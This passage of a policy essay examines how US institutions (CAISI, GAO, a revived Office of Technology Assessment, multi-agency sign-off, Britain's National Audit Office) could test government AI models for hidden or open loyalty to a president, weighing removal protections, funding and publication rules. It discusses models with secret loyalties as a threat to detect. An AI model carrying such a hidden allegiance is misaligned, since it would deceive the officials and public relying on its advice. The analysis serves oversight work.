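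The last group, career civil servants, is still protected for now by 19th-century precedents. Sotomayor warned that the majority's reasoning could end their job protection as well, since many of them exercise some executive power. This protection may matter more to an audit than anything done for the director, because testers are the people who would find a hidden loyalty, and a tester who cannot easily lose her job can refuse to alter a result.

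### Does testing count as executive power?

There is a strong case that an auditor like CAISI does not govern. It has no mandate against anybody. Developers hand over their models under voluntary agreements, and under either bill no government could use the information they supply to regulate them. CAISI mainly produces measurements, which a university laboratory with the same access could also make. If a professor can publish the finding that a model gave different advice when testers swapped the names of two parties, it is hard to see why CAISI would be governing when it reports the same result. The committee's text also expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

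The opposing argument starts from the auditor's position in the government. Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", but not "foist those agencies upon the President". The passage he cited from *Buckley* is about gathering information for the legislature. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and both bills would let its director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. An office that exists to advise the president's staff looks like part of his administration even if it issues no orders.

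Roberts also described investigative powers, like prosecutorial ones, as "quintessentially executive". Testing a volunteered model is barely an investigation, but demanding access to one that a developer or department would rather withhold is much closer, and an auditor testing models for loyalty to the president would need that power. Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, among the bodies likely to lose their independence. The dissent does not settle what the majority meant and may exaggerate the ruling's reach, but the board's work is uncomfortably similar to an AI auditor's.

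On balance, a body that tests by agreement, reports mainly to Congress and belongs to no department has a respectable case for protecting its head from removal. CAISI, as either bill would set it up, has a weak case, more because of its place in the Commerce Department and whom it advises than because of what it does. Congress could strengthen the case by moving the centre out of Commerce. The committee's text only permits a study of moving it within the department, though Transformer reports that some legislators have discussed the Energy, State or Defense Departments instead. None of these moves would strengthen the case, because the president controls all four departments.

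### The price of a binding verdict

The powers that would let an auditor stop a loyal model are also the ones that weaken its claim to independence.

| Auditor's power | What it could do about a model loyal to the president | Claim to removal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Test by agreement and publish | Expose it, if the developer cooperates | The best available, but untested in court |
| Demand access to models and records | Expose it without cooperation | Weaker, since this resembles the FTC's investigations |
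| License private auditors and make rules | Give more people a chance to find it | Weak, since both are forms of regulation |
| Withhold sign-off | Block it | Very weak |

The Great American AI Act would move CAISI from the top of this table towards the bottom. The centre would license and discipline private auditors, refer suspected breaches to the attorney general and set its fees by formal rule. These powers are sensible for a regulator, but they resemble the ones Roberts used to show that the FTC is executive. If Congress later added removal protection, the president's lawyers would have an easy case against it.

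Limiting sign-off to the government's own AI would probably make the problem worse, even though it would not act against private parties. An official whom the president could not dismiss could veto the tools the president gives his staff, and perhaps those he gives the armed forces. A court that objected to an independent trade commission is unlikely to accept that.

Giving an auditor both removal protection and the power to block models carries a further danger. In earlier cases, when the Court struck down a removal protection, it left the rest of the statute in force. According to Paul, Weiss, the *Slaughter* majority did not decide whether that should happen to the FTC. Suppose Congress created a protected auditor whose approval every government model needed, and a court then removed the protection but kept the approval requirement. The president would control an office that could reject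 neutral models and approve a loyal one. Congress would need a new law to take the power back, and the president could veto it. Justice Gorsuch made the same point about existing agencies.

Congress could guard against this by specifying that the sign-off lapses if the protection ends. It could also make the consequence depend on a test's publication, whatever the test found. For example, a law might forbid agencies to use a model until 30 days after a report on it was published. The auditor would then decide nothing for the president, and the rule would resemble the existing procedures for making regulations. The Court has never questioned the legitimacy of those procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service. A law that required a *favourable* report would be riskier, since in 1986 the Court struck down a statute that made the president carry out spending cuts determined by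 an official whom Congress could remove.

A publication rule cannot stop a determined president from reading a damning report, waiting a month and deploying the model. But he would have to do so in public, and a secret loyalty loses most of its use once everyone knows about it. The rule would do much less against open loyalty, which the leader does not hide.

### Devices that leave the president free to dismiss

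Congress can still make it harder to benefit from dismissing an auditor. Several ways of doing this would probably survive *Slaughter* because they do not limit removal, but all are weaker than barring the president from removing the auditor.

**A set term with Senate confirmation.** Roberts approvingly described James Madison's 1789 plan for the comptroller of the Treasury to serve a set term unless the president removed him sooner. Such a term would require a bad director to face the Senate again when it expired, though it would not protect a good one from removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may require the Senate's consent for inferior officers too. Senators could then publicly ask a nominee whether she would test models for loyalty to the president who chose her, though they may not ask if the president's party controls the Senate.

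**Limits on acting heads.** Dismissing the centre's head is most useful to a president who can pick the replacement. The statute could make the centre's senior career deputy its acting head until the Senate confirmed somebody, which would rule out the kind of arrangement that gave CAISI's post to the director of NIST. Congress has set similar rules for inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside departments. A president could respond by dismissing the deputy and then the next in line, though each dismissal would attract more attention. The president's lawyers might also argue that choosing a stand-in is part of controlling the executive branch. A strict time limit on acting service, the usual safeguard elsewhere, could backfire here, because a president who wanted to avoid audits would benefit from leaving the post empty.

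**Guaranteed funding.** The fee fund in the Great American AI Act is the best available design. The director could spend the money without an annual appropriation and carry over what was left, which would remove the yearly opportunity to punish the centre through its budget. But the fund would not force a compliant director to spend anything. In February 2025 the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve, declined to take the next instalment. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a minimum number of tests each year on the models that federal agencies use most. Fees would also make the centre depend on developers, and charging fees by rule is a regulatory act that weakens any claim to protection from removal.

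**Automatic publication.** Under both bills, the centre's own test results stay private unless the director chooses otherwise. A statute could instead require the centre to publish each result after a fixed period unless the director signed a statement saying that she was withholding it and why. A new director who wanted to suppress a finding would then have to leave a record of doing so, and staff who refused to help could cite the law. For this to work, Congress would have to narrow the clause that gives developers a veto over information they supplied. The rule could not compel anyone to test for loyalty, and it would not cover findings the executive had classified unless the law provided for that too.

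**A board could run the auditor instead of a director.** The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority vote, before an agency acts. Those rules suit an agency whose actions people fear, but the fear with an auditor is that it won't report what it finds. A president could prevent it from reporting by dismissing enough members to break the quorum. The auditor would instead need a rule that it publishes its findings unless a supermajority votes to withhold them. Even then, a president could dismiss the members who wanted to publish, since *Slaughter* lets him remove commissioners who exercise executive power.

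**Notice to Congress with reasons.** The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with his reasons, before removing an inspector general. Trump did not do this when he dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The same rule would give an AI auditor a month to finish a test, publish it or ask for a hearing. The president would also have to put his reasons in writing, and others could compare them with what the auditor had been about to report. After *Slaughter*, his lawyers could argue that the 30-day wait unlawfully restricts removal. Requiring him to explain a dismissal within a few days of making it would be safer in court, but by then the auditor would have lost her access to the model. Either kind of notice goes to committees that the president's own party may control, and it would help only if they wanted to know what she had found.

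## An auditor that reports to the legislature

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor since 1921, checks how the executive spends money and runs its programmes. It sits in the legislative branch, and no law lets the president dismiss its head. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a similar check on the AI models the government uses.

The evaluator that Dillingham and colleagues propose would have legal authority to test any model in government use, including the commercial ones that most offices run. Its staff would red-team the models to see whether they put the law and the Constitution above everyone in the executive branch. They would report the results to Congress and publish them where possible. The proposal does not call for the evaluator to sign off on models.

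The proposal has two published versions, which name different hosts for the evaluator. The one on the Foundation for American Innovation's website suggests GAO or "a new body similarly insulated from executive control". The newsletter version suggests an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment. After *Slaughter*, a new body outside Congress could end up with members whom the president can dismiss. The newsletter version avoids that risk by keeping the evaluator in the legislative branch.

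The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science from the early 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority defunded it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive it with an appropriation alone. Six senators and six representatives governed the office, with equal numbers from each party, which is a better safeguard against one-party control than anything at GAO. But its staff wrote studies and did not test products, and its closure shows how easily a legislature can get rid of its own experts.

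Both versions test for loyalty to the executive. Congressional staff use the same commercial models, so a model could also favour a Speaker of the House, and an evaluator whose budget the Speaker controlled would have little reason to check for this. The danger is smaller because a Speaker shares power with hundreds of colleagues and does not grant export licences. Congress could address it with almost no extra effort by telling the evaluator to look for loyalty to any officeholder.

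### Belonging to Congress or reporting to it

A legislature can also get reports from an auditor that remains in the executive branch. Congress could leave CAISI in the Commerce Department and require its director to send any finding about a model's loyalty directly to the House and Senate. This would cost little, and CAISI would keep its agreements with developers and its contacts in the security agencies.

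Inspectors general already work roughly this way. When one reports a serious problem, the head of the department must pass the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged that a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence took legal advice and did not send the complaint to Congress. The inspector general then told the congressional committees that it existed, without revealing its contents, and they received it about two weeks later. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

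The duty to report worked in that case because one official was willing to tell Congress that something was missing. The executive also disputes how far such duties can go. Congress once ordered the privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security to report to it without prior comment from the department or the White House budget office. In 2008 the Justice Department advised that the president's staff could still review the report because the president supervises what his subordinates tell Congress, an argument that *Slaughter* can only have strengthened.

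The executive can't edit the reports of an auditor inside the legislative branch, but it holds the contracts, instructions and usage logs that the auditor needs to see.

### What the Constitution allows

*Buckley v. Valeo*, the 1976 case that Roberts cited in *Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members. A commission chosen this way could gather information, as a committee of Congress can, but could not make rules or sue to enforce the law, because only officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes may do that. Testing a model and reporting the result would clearly be permitted.

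The president appoints the comptroller general, who heads GAO, with the Senate's consent, but Congress can remove him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about the comptroller general's role in spending cuts, the Supreme Court reasoned that any official Congress can remove is its agent and so may not execute the law. The Court applied this reasoning even though Congress had never removed a comptroller general.

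Congress also cannot keep the final decision for itself. Immigration law used to let either chamber cancel the attorney general's decision to let a foreigner stay in the country, and the House used this power against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

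If GAO found that a model used across the Treasury buried bad news about the president, it could publish the finding, and its staff could testify about it. But neither GAO nor a congressional committee could order the Treasury to switch the model off. Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

Congress can give GAO something somewhat closer to a power to block. When a losing bidder challenges a federal contract at GAO, the law usually halts the contract during GAO's review, although the agency can override the halt for urgent reasons. GAO's final decision is only a recommendation. A federal appeals court upheld this arrangement after *Bowsher*. A similar law could delay the purchase of a model until GAO had tested it, but the agency could then buy the model whatever the test found.

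Congress also controls spending. A single chamber can refuse to fund the use of a particular model, because a spending bill needs both chambers, but the president may prefer a shutdown to giving way. Committees often get their way without such a standoff. Congress has continued to write clauses requiring committee approval into spending laws since *Chadha*, and agencies often comply because the same committees will decide their next budget.

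GAO has one power that goes well beyond reporting. The 1974 budget law, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Section 1016*, lets the comptroller general sue to make the executive release money that Congress has voted, after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days of its session. After *Buckley*, the courts probably would not uphold this power, and a 1970s suit under the law ended without a ruling on whether the power is valid. It would be a poor precedent for suing to get a disloyal model withdrawn.

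So an auditor that belongs to Congress can report, and its involvement can delay a purchase, but it cannot have sign-off authority. This limit may also protect it. The president appoints both the comptroller general and the Librarian of Congress to lead legislative branch agencies. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian, who, unlike the comptroller general, had no protection from removal. But after *Slaughter*, a president's lawyers could argue that a comptroller general who executes the law must answer to the president. That argument would be much harder to make against an official who only tests systems and publishes the results.

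### How GAO gets its head

The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* gives the comptroller general a single 15-year term. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties and both chambers recommends at least three people to the president, who does not have to choose one of them. Congress can remove the comptroller general by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, a felony, or conduct involving moral turpitude.

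Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown has led GAO in an acting role since. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland for the post. Ueland is the deputy director for management at OMB, which GAO has repeatedly accused of breaking the budget law. Krawzak (2026) reported in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* that no senior OMB official had been put forward for the job before.

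The commission seems never to have met. Its members had less than 24 hours to suggest names, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), a letter from a watchdog group that opposes the nomination. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible, replied correctly that last time each party had simply sent in its own list, but the earlier commissions did more than that. The commission interviewed about 20 candidates over two years before the parties split in 2010, according to Krawzak's *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (2026). After a similar split in the 1990s, President Bill Clinton chose David Walker, who was on the Republicans' list, the Democrats' list and Clinton's own.

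Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and said that he had hardly discussed the job with his superior at OMB (Heckman and Newhouse, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026) reported that Senator John Curtis, a Republican who had worried that the nomination was too partisan, now believes Ueland will protect GAO's independence. There is some reason to trust the design of the post, because a comptroller general cannot serve again and so has little to gain from pleasing the president who chose him. Ueland would also serve about 13 years beyond the end of Trump's term.

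The same protections would be a serious problem if the senators had misjudged the comptroller general. The president can veto a joint resolution, so he could shield a friendly comptroller general unless two thirds of each chamber voted to remove him. A loyal head of CAISI would probably leave with the president who appointed her, but a loyal comptroller general confirmed this winter could stay until 2041.

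*Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported on 1 December that the committee had approved Ueland. It also reported that Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping him out of a group vote on several nominees, so the full Senate would have to consider him separately.

Congress could avoid such fights by choosing the comptroller general itself. Republicans proposed this in *H.R. 4296* (1998), and Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, offered a similar amendment in 2025 but withdrew it. Both proposals came from the party opposed to the sitting president. Under *Buckley*, a comptroller general chosen by Congress could not enforce the law but could still test AI models and report on them.

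A vacancy does less harm at GAO than at CAISI because the law lets GAO's own leadership decide who fills in. Williams Brown's position has not kept GAO from criticising the president. *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (Roll Call, 2026) reported in September that GAO had again found it unlawful for a president to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress can act. Trump was cancelling $810 million this way.

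### GAO's money

The president must pass GAO's budget request to Congress unchanged, so he cannot use his own budget to cut the office's funding, but Congress can cut it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2025), House appropriators proposed $415 million for GAO in fiscal 2026, about half its existing funding. The Senate committee voted 26 to 1 for a bill that kept funding flat, and Congress enacted $811.9 million.

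In May 2026 the House committee again proposed cutting GAO's budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) puts the proposal for fiscal 2027 at $611.9 million, a cut of about a quarter. GAO had asked for $860.1 million. Senate Republicans offered $860 million in November, according to Heller (2026), *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*. Both House bills would also have stopped GAO from suing over withheld money unless both chambers agreed.

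Republicans controlled both chambers throughout these fights, and they disagreed among themselves about how far to punish an auditor that embarrasses a president of their own party. GAO kept its funding only because the Senate twice resisted cuts.

An AI testing team would be a small part of GAO's budget. CAISI's annual appropriation is a little over one per cent of GAO's, and a team as large as UK AISI would need about a tenth of GAO's budget. A small team inside a big agency is harder to single out for cuts than a separate body like the old Office of Technology Assessment.

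### Staff and records

GAO is weaker on technical staff. It has had a science and technology team since 2019, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing how agencies manage AI. That work mostly concerns paperwork, such as whether an agency keeps a complete list of its AI systems and monitors how they perform. Finding a hidden loyalty requires people who can train large models and analyze their internals, and AI companies pay those people far more than GAO can. GAO would have to recruit a new kind of employee or hire outside researchers.

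Unlike CAISI, the comptroller general has a legal right to demand the records of executive agencies and to go to court if an agency refuses. For an AI audit, the useful records would include contracts, the vendor's answers to procurement questions and the system prompts an agency has written. A model's weights are usually the vendor's property and may never reach the agency, so Congress would have to grant access to them separately.

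The right has exceptions, and the incumbent group controls the most important ones. GAO may not sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, according to the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. The president or the director of OMB can also block a suit for certain internal records by certifying in writing that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. The Office of Legal Counsel (1980), the Justice Department's legal advisers, noted that Congress expected officials to use this exception sparingly. The exception covers the kind of internal deliberation that an official's conversations with an AI adviser would contain, and any tilt in the advice would show up in those conversations.

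GAO's record in court is also discouraging. In February 2002 it sued for the names of people who had met an energy policy group led by Vice President Dick Cheney. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* explains that a federal judge dismissed the case that December because the comptroller general had suffered no injury of his own. GAO did not appeal. Congress responded with the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017*, which restated GAO's right to sue. The act helps, but a president who refused to hand over an AI system's instructions could still spend years arguing that judges should stay out of a dispute between the other two branches.

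Agencies can also refuse to cooperate. OMB argues that GAO has no authority over the administration because GAO belongs to the legislature. In November 2026, Government Executive reported that the agriculture secretary had rebuffed a GAO review of staff relocations, so it was not known how the relocations had been planned.

### When the president's party runs Congress

The hardest case for the proposal is a legislature controlled by the president's allies, because the majority may not want a test that could embarrass him. But GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as the chairman's, so the opposition could request a loyalty test without the majority's agreement. The comptroller general can also start one on his own initiative. In 2025 a House committee rejected an amendment that would have required GAO to notify the appropriations committees before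 doing work that Congress had not requested and the law did not require. A majority that wanted to protect a loyal model could revive the amendment.

Events in 2025 and 2026 moderately support the proposal. GAO kept publishing findings that the president disliked, and it kept its budget. But those findings changed little, because the administration rejected them and Congress did not make it act on them. A report finding that a model favoured the president would at least reach the press and the courts, even if the majority in Congress defended the model.

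An auditor's position should improve in January 2027, when Democrats are due to take over the House. They will probably control the Senate too, since Krawzak expects Murray to chair its appropriations committee. The comptroller general must by law evaluate a government programme if either chamber orders it, so the House could then demand a study of how departments use a particular model without asking the president or the Senate. Forethought, which wants GAO to do more auditing of AI in national security, expected a Congress run by the other party to have more reason to oversee the executive.

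An opposition majority might instead exaggerate the auditor's findings. Loyalty tests will often give ambiguous results, such as a model that praises one party's tax plan slightly more than the other's, and a hostile committee would be tempted to present these as evidence of a plot. The White House would then dismiss sound findings along with weak ones. Russ Vought, OMB's director, already calls GAO "hyper partisan" and says its legal judgements depend on which party holds the White House. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the same tests on a fixed schedule under presidents of both parties and publishing the questions so that others can repeat them.

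If the Senate confirms Ueland before the new Congress meets, the House could order a study, but he would decide who carried it out and how the report described the results. If the Senate does not confirm him by then, the president will need a nominee whom the new Senate can accept.

### Britain's National Audit Office

In a parliamentary system, the government's party normally controls the legislature, so an auditor that reports to the legislature also needs protection from it. Britain addresses this through the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments. Its head, the comptroller and auditor general, is an officer of the House of Commons.

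| | GAO | National Audit Office |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the head | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | The prime minister proposes, with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, and the Commons approves |
| Term | 15 years, once only | 10 years, once only |
| Removal | Impeachment, or a joint resolution for stated causes | A vote of both Houses of Parliament |
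| Budget | Congress decides each year | A commission of MPs reviews it before the Commons votes |
| Choosing what to audit | Laws and committees set most of the work | The head decides |

By convention an opposition MP chairs the Public Accounts Committee, so a prime minister with a large majority still needs an opponent's agreement to appoint the auditor. The American system gives the opposition no such veto, since the commission only recommends candidates and a bare majority of the Senate can confirm one. The British arrangement is better for a loyalty audit, although a government with a large enough majority could change the law.

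The NAO's head must also confirm that Parliament has authorised any withdrawal the Treasury makes from the government's main account before the money can be drawn. *Bowsher* would rule out this kind of sign-off in the United States. Britain does not separate its executive from its legislature as the American Constitution does, so Parliament could pass a law requiring his approval for AI models as well.

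The NAO may not, however, question the merits of a department's policy objectives. That rule keeps it out of party politics, but it would also stop the NAO from examining much of what open loyalty involves. If ministers made it their policy that the government's AI assistant should defend the government's record, the NAO could examine whether the assistant was good value for money but not whether it should exist. The rule would be less of an obstacle with a secret loyalty, because no minister would declare one as an objective. The NAO could also audit UK AISI, which is part of a department it already audits, and ask whether the institute had ever looked for such a loyalty. Like GAO, the NAO has so far studied how government manages AI and has not tested the models.

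Members of the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions, including GAO and the NAO, agreed on eight principles of independence in the Mexico Declaration of 2007. These include secure tenure for the head, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide what to publish and when, and adequate funding. Under the declaration, an office should also be free to choose what to audit without direction from the legislature or the executive. The NAO meets that standard better than GAO, which spends most of its time on requests from Congress.

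The declaration also tells auditors to stay out of the management of the bodies they audit. If an auditor approved a model that turned out to be loyal to the president, it would have to judge its own decision and would have a reason not to investigate thoroughly. So even where a constitution lets the auditor approve models, there is a case for giving that job to another body.

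## Sign-off by several agencies or by allied governments

An audit office should not approve models that it may later have to investigate, but other bodies could. If several of them had to approve an AI system before the government used it, a president who wanted a loyal system would have to win over all of them. Each has its own staff and its own reasons to object. Intelligence officers do not want software to soften their reports before they reach the White House, and generals do not want drones that would still obey a president after he left office.

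A president who needs only one auditor's approval just has to find an auditor who will comply. If three agencies must agree, he has to persuade three agency heads and their advisers, any of whom could refuse, resign or call a reporter.

### Who proposes shared approval

Forethought's report on coups advises governments to have several public bodies oversee the development and use of military AI. If a country merged its most advanced AI work into one national project, Forethought would add legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations to the overseers. The report also suggests that regulation could require approval before certain dangerous deployments. A body that oversees a system may still be unable to stop it. Requiring several agencies to sign off on every government model, including office assistants, would go well beyond this advice.

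American surveillance law has required shared approval since 1978. To wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the United States, the FBI normally needs a senior official's certification, the attorney general's approval and an order from a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The president can dismiss the official and the attorney general but not the judge.

The arrangement has lasted, but it is a weaker check than the number of signatures suggests. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The approvers had all signed because they all relied on what the FBI had written.

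A president can also bypass the officials whose approval is required. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush ran a surveillance programme outside the court and renewed it every few weeks with the attorney general's signature. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to sign because Justice Department lawyers thought part of the programme was illegal. Bush renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of Comey's. He changed the programme only after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. The public did not learn of the programme until the end of 2005.

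### What extra approvals are worth

Suppose three agencies must all approve an AI system, and each would refuse one it knew to be disloyal with probability 0.3. If the agencies decide independently, the probability that all three approve a system they know to be disloyal is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the probability that at least one refuses is about 0.66. With ten such agencies, the probability of at least one refusal rises to about 0.97. Even timid officials are a serious obstacle if there are enough of them and they do not influence one another.

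Now suppose that one person appoints all three heads and has a 0.8 probability of being able to override them all at once, by replacing them, instructing them or rewriting the rule. A refusal then holds with probability 0.2, so the chance of stopping the system falls to 0.2 × 0.66, or 0.13. Adding agencies helps little, because even with so many that one was sure to refuse, the system would still get through with probability 0.8.

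An ally that the executive cannot override changes the result much more. If it too refuses with probability 0.3, the system passes only when the domestic agencies let it through (0.87) and the ally agrees (0.7). The chance of stopping the system rises from 0.13 to 0.39, and the ally alone would account for 0.30 of that.

Approvers also sometimes refuse sound systems by mistake, because a test gave a false alarm or an official was too cautious. If each refuses 5 per cent of sound systems this way, three independent approvers would together block 14 per cent. The table uses the same invented numbers, and its last two rows assume that the appointer overrides mistaken refusals as often as justified ones.

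| Arrangement | Chance of stopping a disloyal system | Sound systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 0.30 | 5% |
| Three independent agencies, any of which can refuse | 0.66 | 14% |
| Three independent agencies, two of which must refuse | 0.22 | Under 1% |
| Three agencies that one appointer can override | 0.13 | 3% |
| The same three agencies and one ally | 0.39 | 8% |

Requiring two of the three agencies to refuse before a system is blocked nearly eliminates mistaken rejections, but it also makes the three together less likely than one agency alone to stop a disloyal system. That rule suits ordinary office software better than weapons, where a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a delay.

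The example also assumes that the agencies know the system is disloyal. If they all rely on one test that misses half of such systems, every figure in the middle column halves, and the three agencies and the ally together stop a disloyal system only about one time in five. The approvers in the Carter Page case likewise all relied on the same information. Separate tests would help, though they cost more and need skilled staff that most agencies lack.

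The 0.8 is the least certain number. Bush's experience suggests that it depends on how many people would resign and on whether outsiders would find out. It may also depend on the other column, since Forethought warns that power-seekers can more easily remove rules that greatly reduce productivity. If the approvals had held up one sound system in seven, a president would have a popular reason to abolish them, even if his real reason was different.

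### The contest over who tests models

American agencies share a president, so they lack the independence that the example requires. Their 2026 contest over who should lead AI model testing gives some idea of how much their separate interests matter.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with three more developers. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Gold reported in CNN's *'It feels like early COVID'*, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign.

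The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop volunteering their models if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the testing as weaponised. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, Washington Post) quotes a person who called the contest a "knife fight".

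The rivalry reflected a real disagreement over who should examine AI models. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and national security officials thought intelligence agencies should examine such a model before its release. Others in the administration told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff and that the secrecy rules of the National Security Agency (NSA) would complicate the work.

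Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, although cabinet members supported the order. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, apparently changed his mind, despite no longer running any agency and having no formal vote. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites reports that Sacks told Trump the order might slow American companies. Neither the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, nor Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had any warning.

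The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, divides the work among several agencies but leaves the main decision to the NSA's director. The Treasury and two security agencies design the classified hacking tests and need only consult Commerce. The director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". He must consult several colleagues, but none of them can overrule him or block his decision.

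The order also says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, so it does not require developers to get an agency's sign-off before releasing a model. The Brennan Center notes that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, though they might fear retaliation.

CAISI lost influence that month, although nobody abolished it. Cairncross was one of the officials who told it to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. Gold reports that CAISI was also kept out of meetings between agencies. Senator Budd seems to have understood who was in charge, since his office addressed his letter about the halt to Cairncross and the White House science adviser rather than to the commerce secretary, who formally runs the centre. If a future law required agencies only to consult one another, a president could prevent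 an agency from objecting by not inviting it. Under a law that required each agency's signature, an agency's absence would count as a refusal.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, fared better than his testers. He had been out of favour until he signed the letter that put export controls on Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. A senior official then told reporters that Lutnick was "fixing a problem" rather than being one. The argument for shared approval assumes that an agency acts as a single approver with its own interests. Lutnick's experience suggests that an agency head's interests can depend heavily on the president's opinion of him, even when his staff want something else.

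The rivalry did some good by producing leaks, from which reporters learned most of this, and disputes that a single ministry might have kept quiet. But the agencies' objections only delayed or reshaped decisions that the president or his closest staff then made. The one outright block of the summer, Lutnick's own export controls, gave way after Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed for the models' return.

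None of these disputes was about whom a model serves, so they are indirect evidence. Officials might resist a disloyal model more firmly than they defended their jurisdiction. Or they might keep quieter, because objecting would mean accusing the president.

### The argument for putting one office in charge

Administration officials told CNN that spreading the work across agencies was right for a technology that affects so many industries. Frazier draws the opposite lesson from the same months, arguing that attackers exploit divided authority and that AI will move faster than agencies can consult one another. He wants Congress to give the cyber director "primary responsibility" for strategy, as it did for the US trade representative in the 1970s. The director now has few powers independent of the president, and his influence depends on whether the president trusts him.

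This argument is strong in emergencies. If a model starts attacking hospitals, three agencies should not have to agree before anyone responds. The argument is much weaker when a department is choosing an assistant it will use for years, because a month's delay does little harm and a mistake could affect every memo the department writes. A sensible law would let one official switch a system off immediately but require several to switch it on.

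### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

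The list resembles what supporters of shared approval want, since it covers intelligence, defence, finance and consumer protection. However, Trump's announcement gave the Force's members a coordinating role and did not require their approval for anything. They also all work for him. Until *Slaughter*, the trade commission's chairman could have claimed some independence as a commissioner. Vance is the only person named whom Trump cannot dismiss from office, but a vice president who hopes to succeed the president has his own reasons to stay on good terms with him.

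The choice of members shows how easily an agency can be left out. The federal cybersecurity agency helps design the classified tests under the June order but is not a member of the Force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the Force, according to ABC News. In May, Cairncross's office had wanted to put AI testing under the official who now leads the Force, though nobody has reported that the Force itself tests models.

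The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) follows a similar pattern. It re-established a committee on the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence send their chief information officers, and a member of the National Security Council's staff chairs the committee, a role the Pentagon used to hold.

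Presidents of both parties have used committees like these effectively to settle disputes among departments. But the committees cannot serve as a check on the president, who has the final say in those disputes. In the invented example, they would increase the number of agencies without changing the 0.8.

Members of Congress can at least send questions to the Force. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton as its chair to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. A single chair is easier to question than six departments, which modestly helps anyone trying to find out whether the government has ever tested a model for loyalty.

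### Do divided security forces prevent coups?

Rulers who fear their generals have long divided their forces, using a presidential guard or a militarised police to counterbalance the regular army. This practice is the closest thing to a real-world test of the idea that plots fail when they need too many people.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had divided their security forces. Her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) uses data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years and case studies from several continents. A rival force has reasons to resist a coup, and its presence makes it harder for plotters to coordinate. But creating a rival force can anger the regular army and provoke a coup attempt, and resistance can turn a short coup into a civil war.

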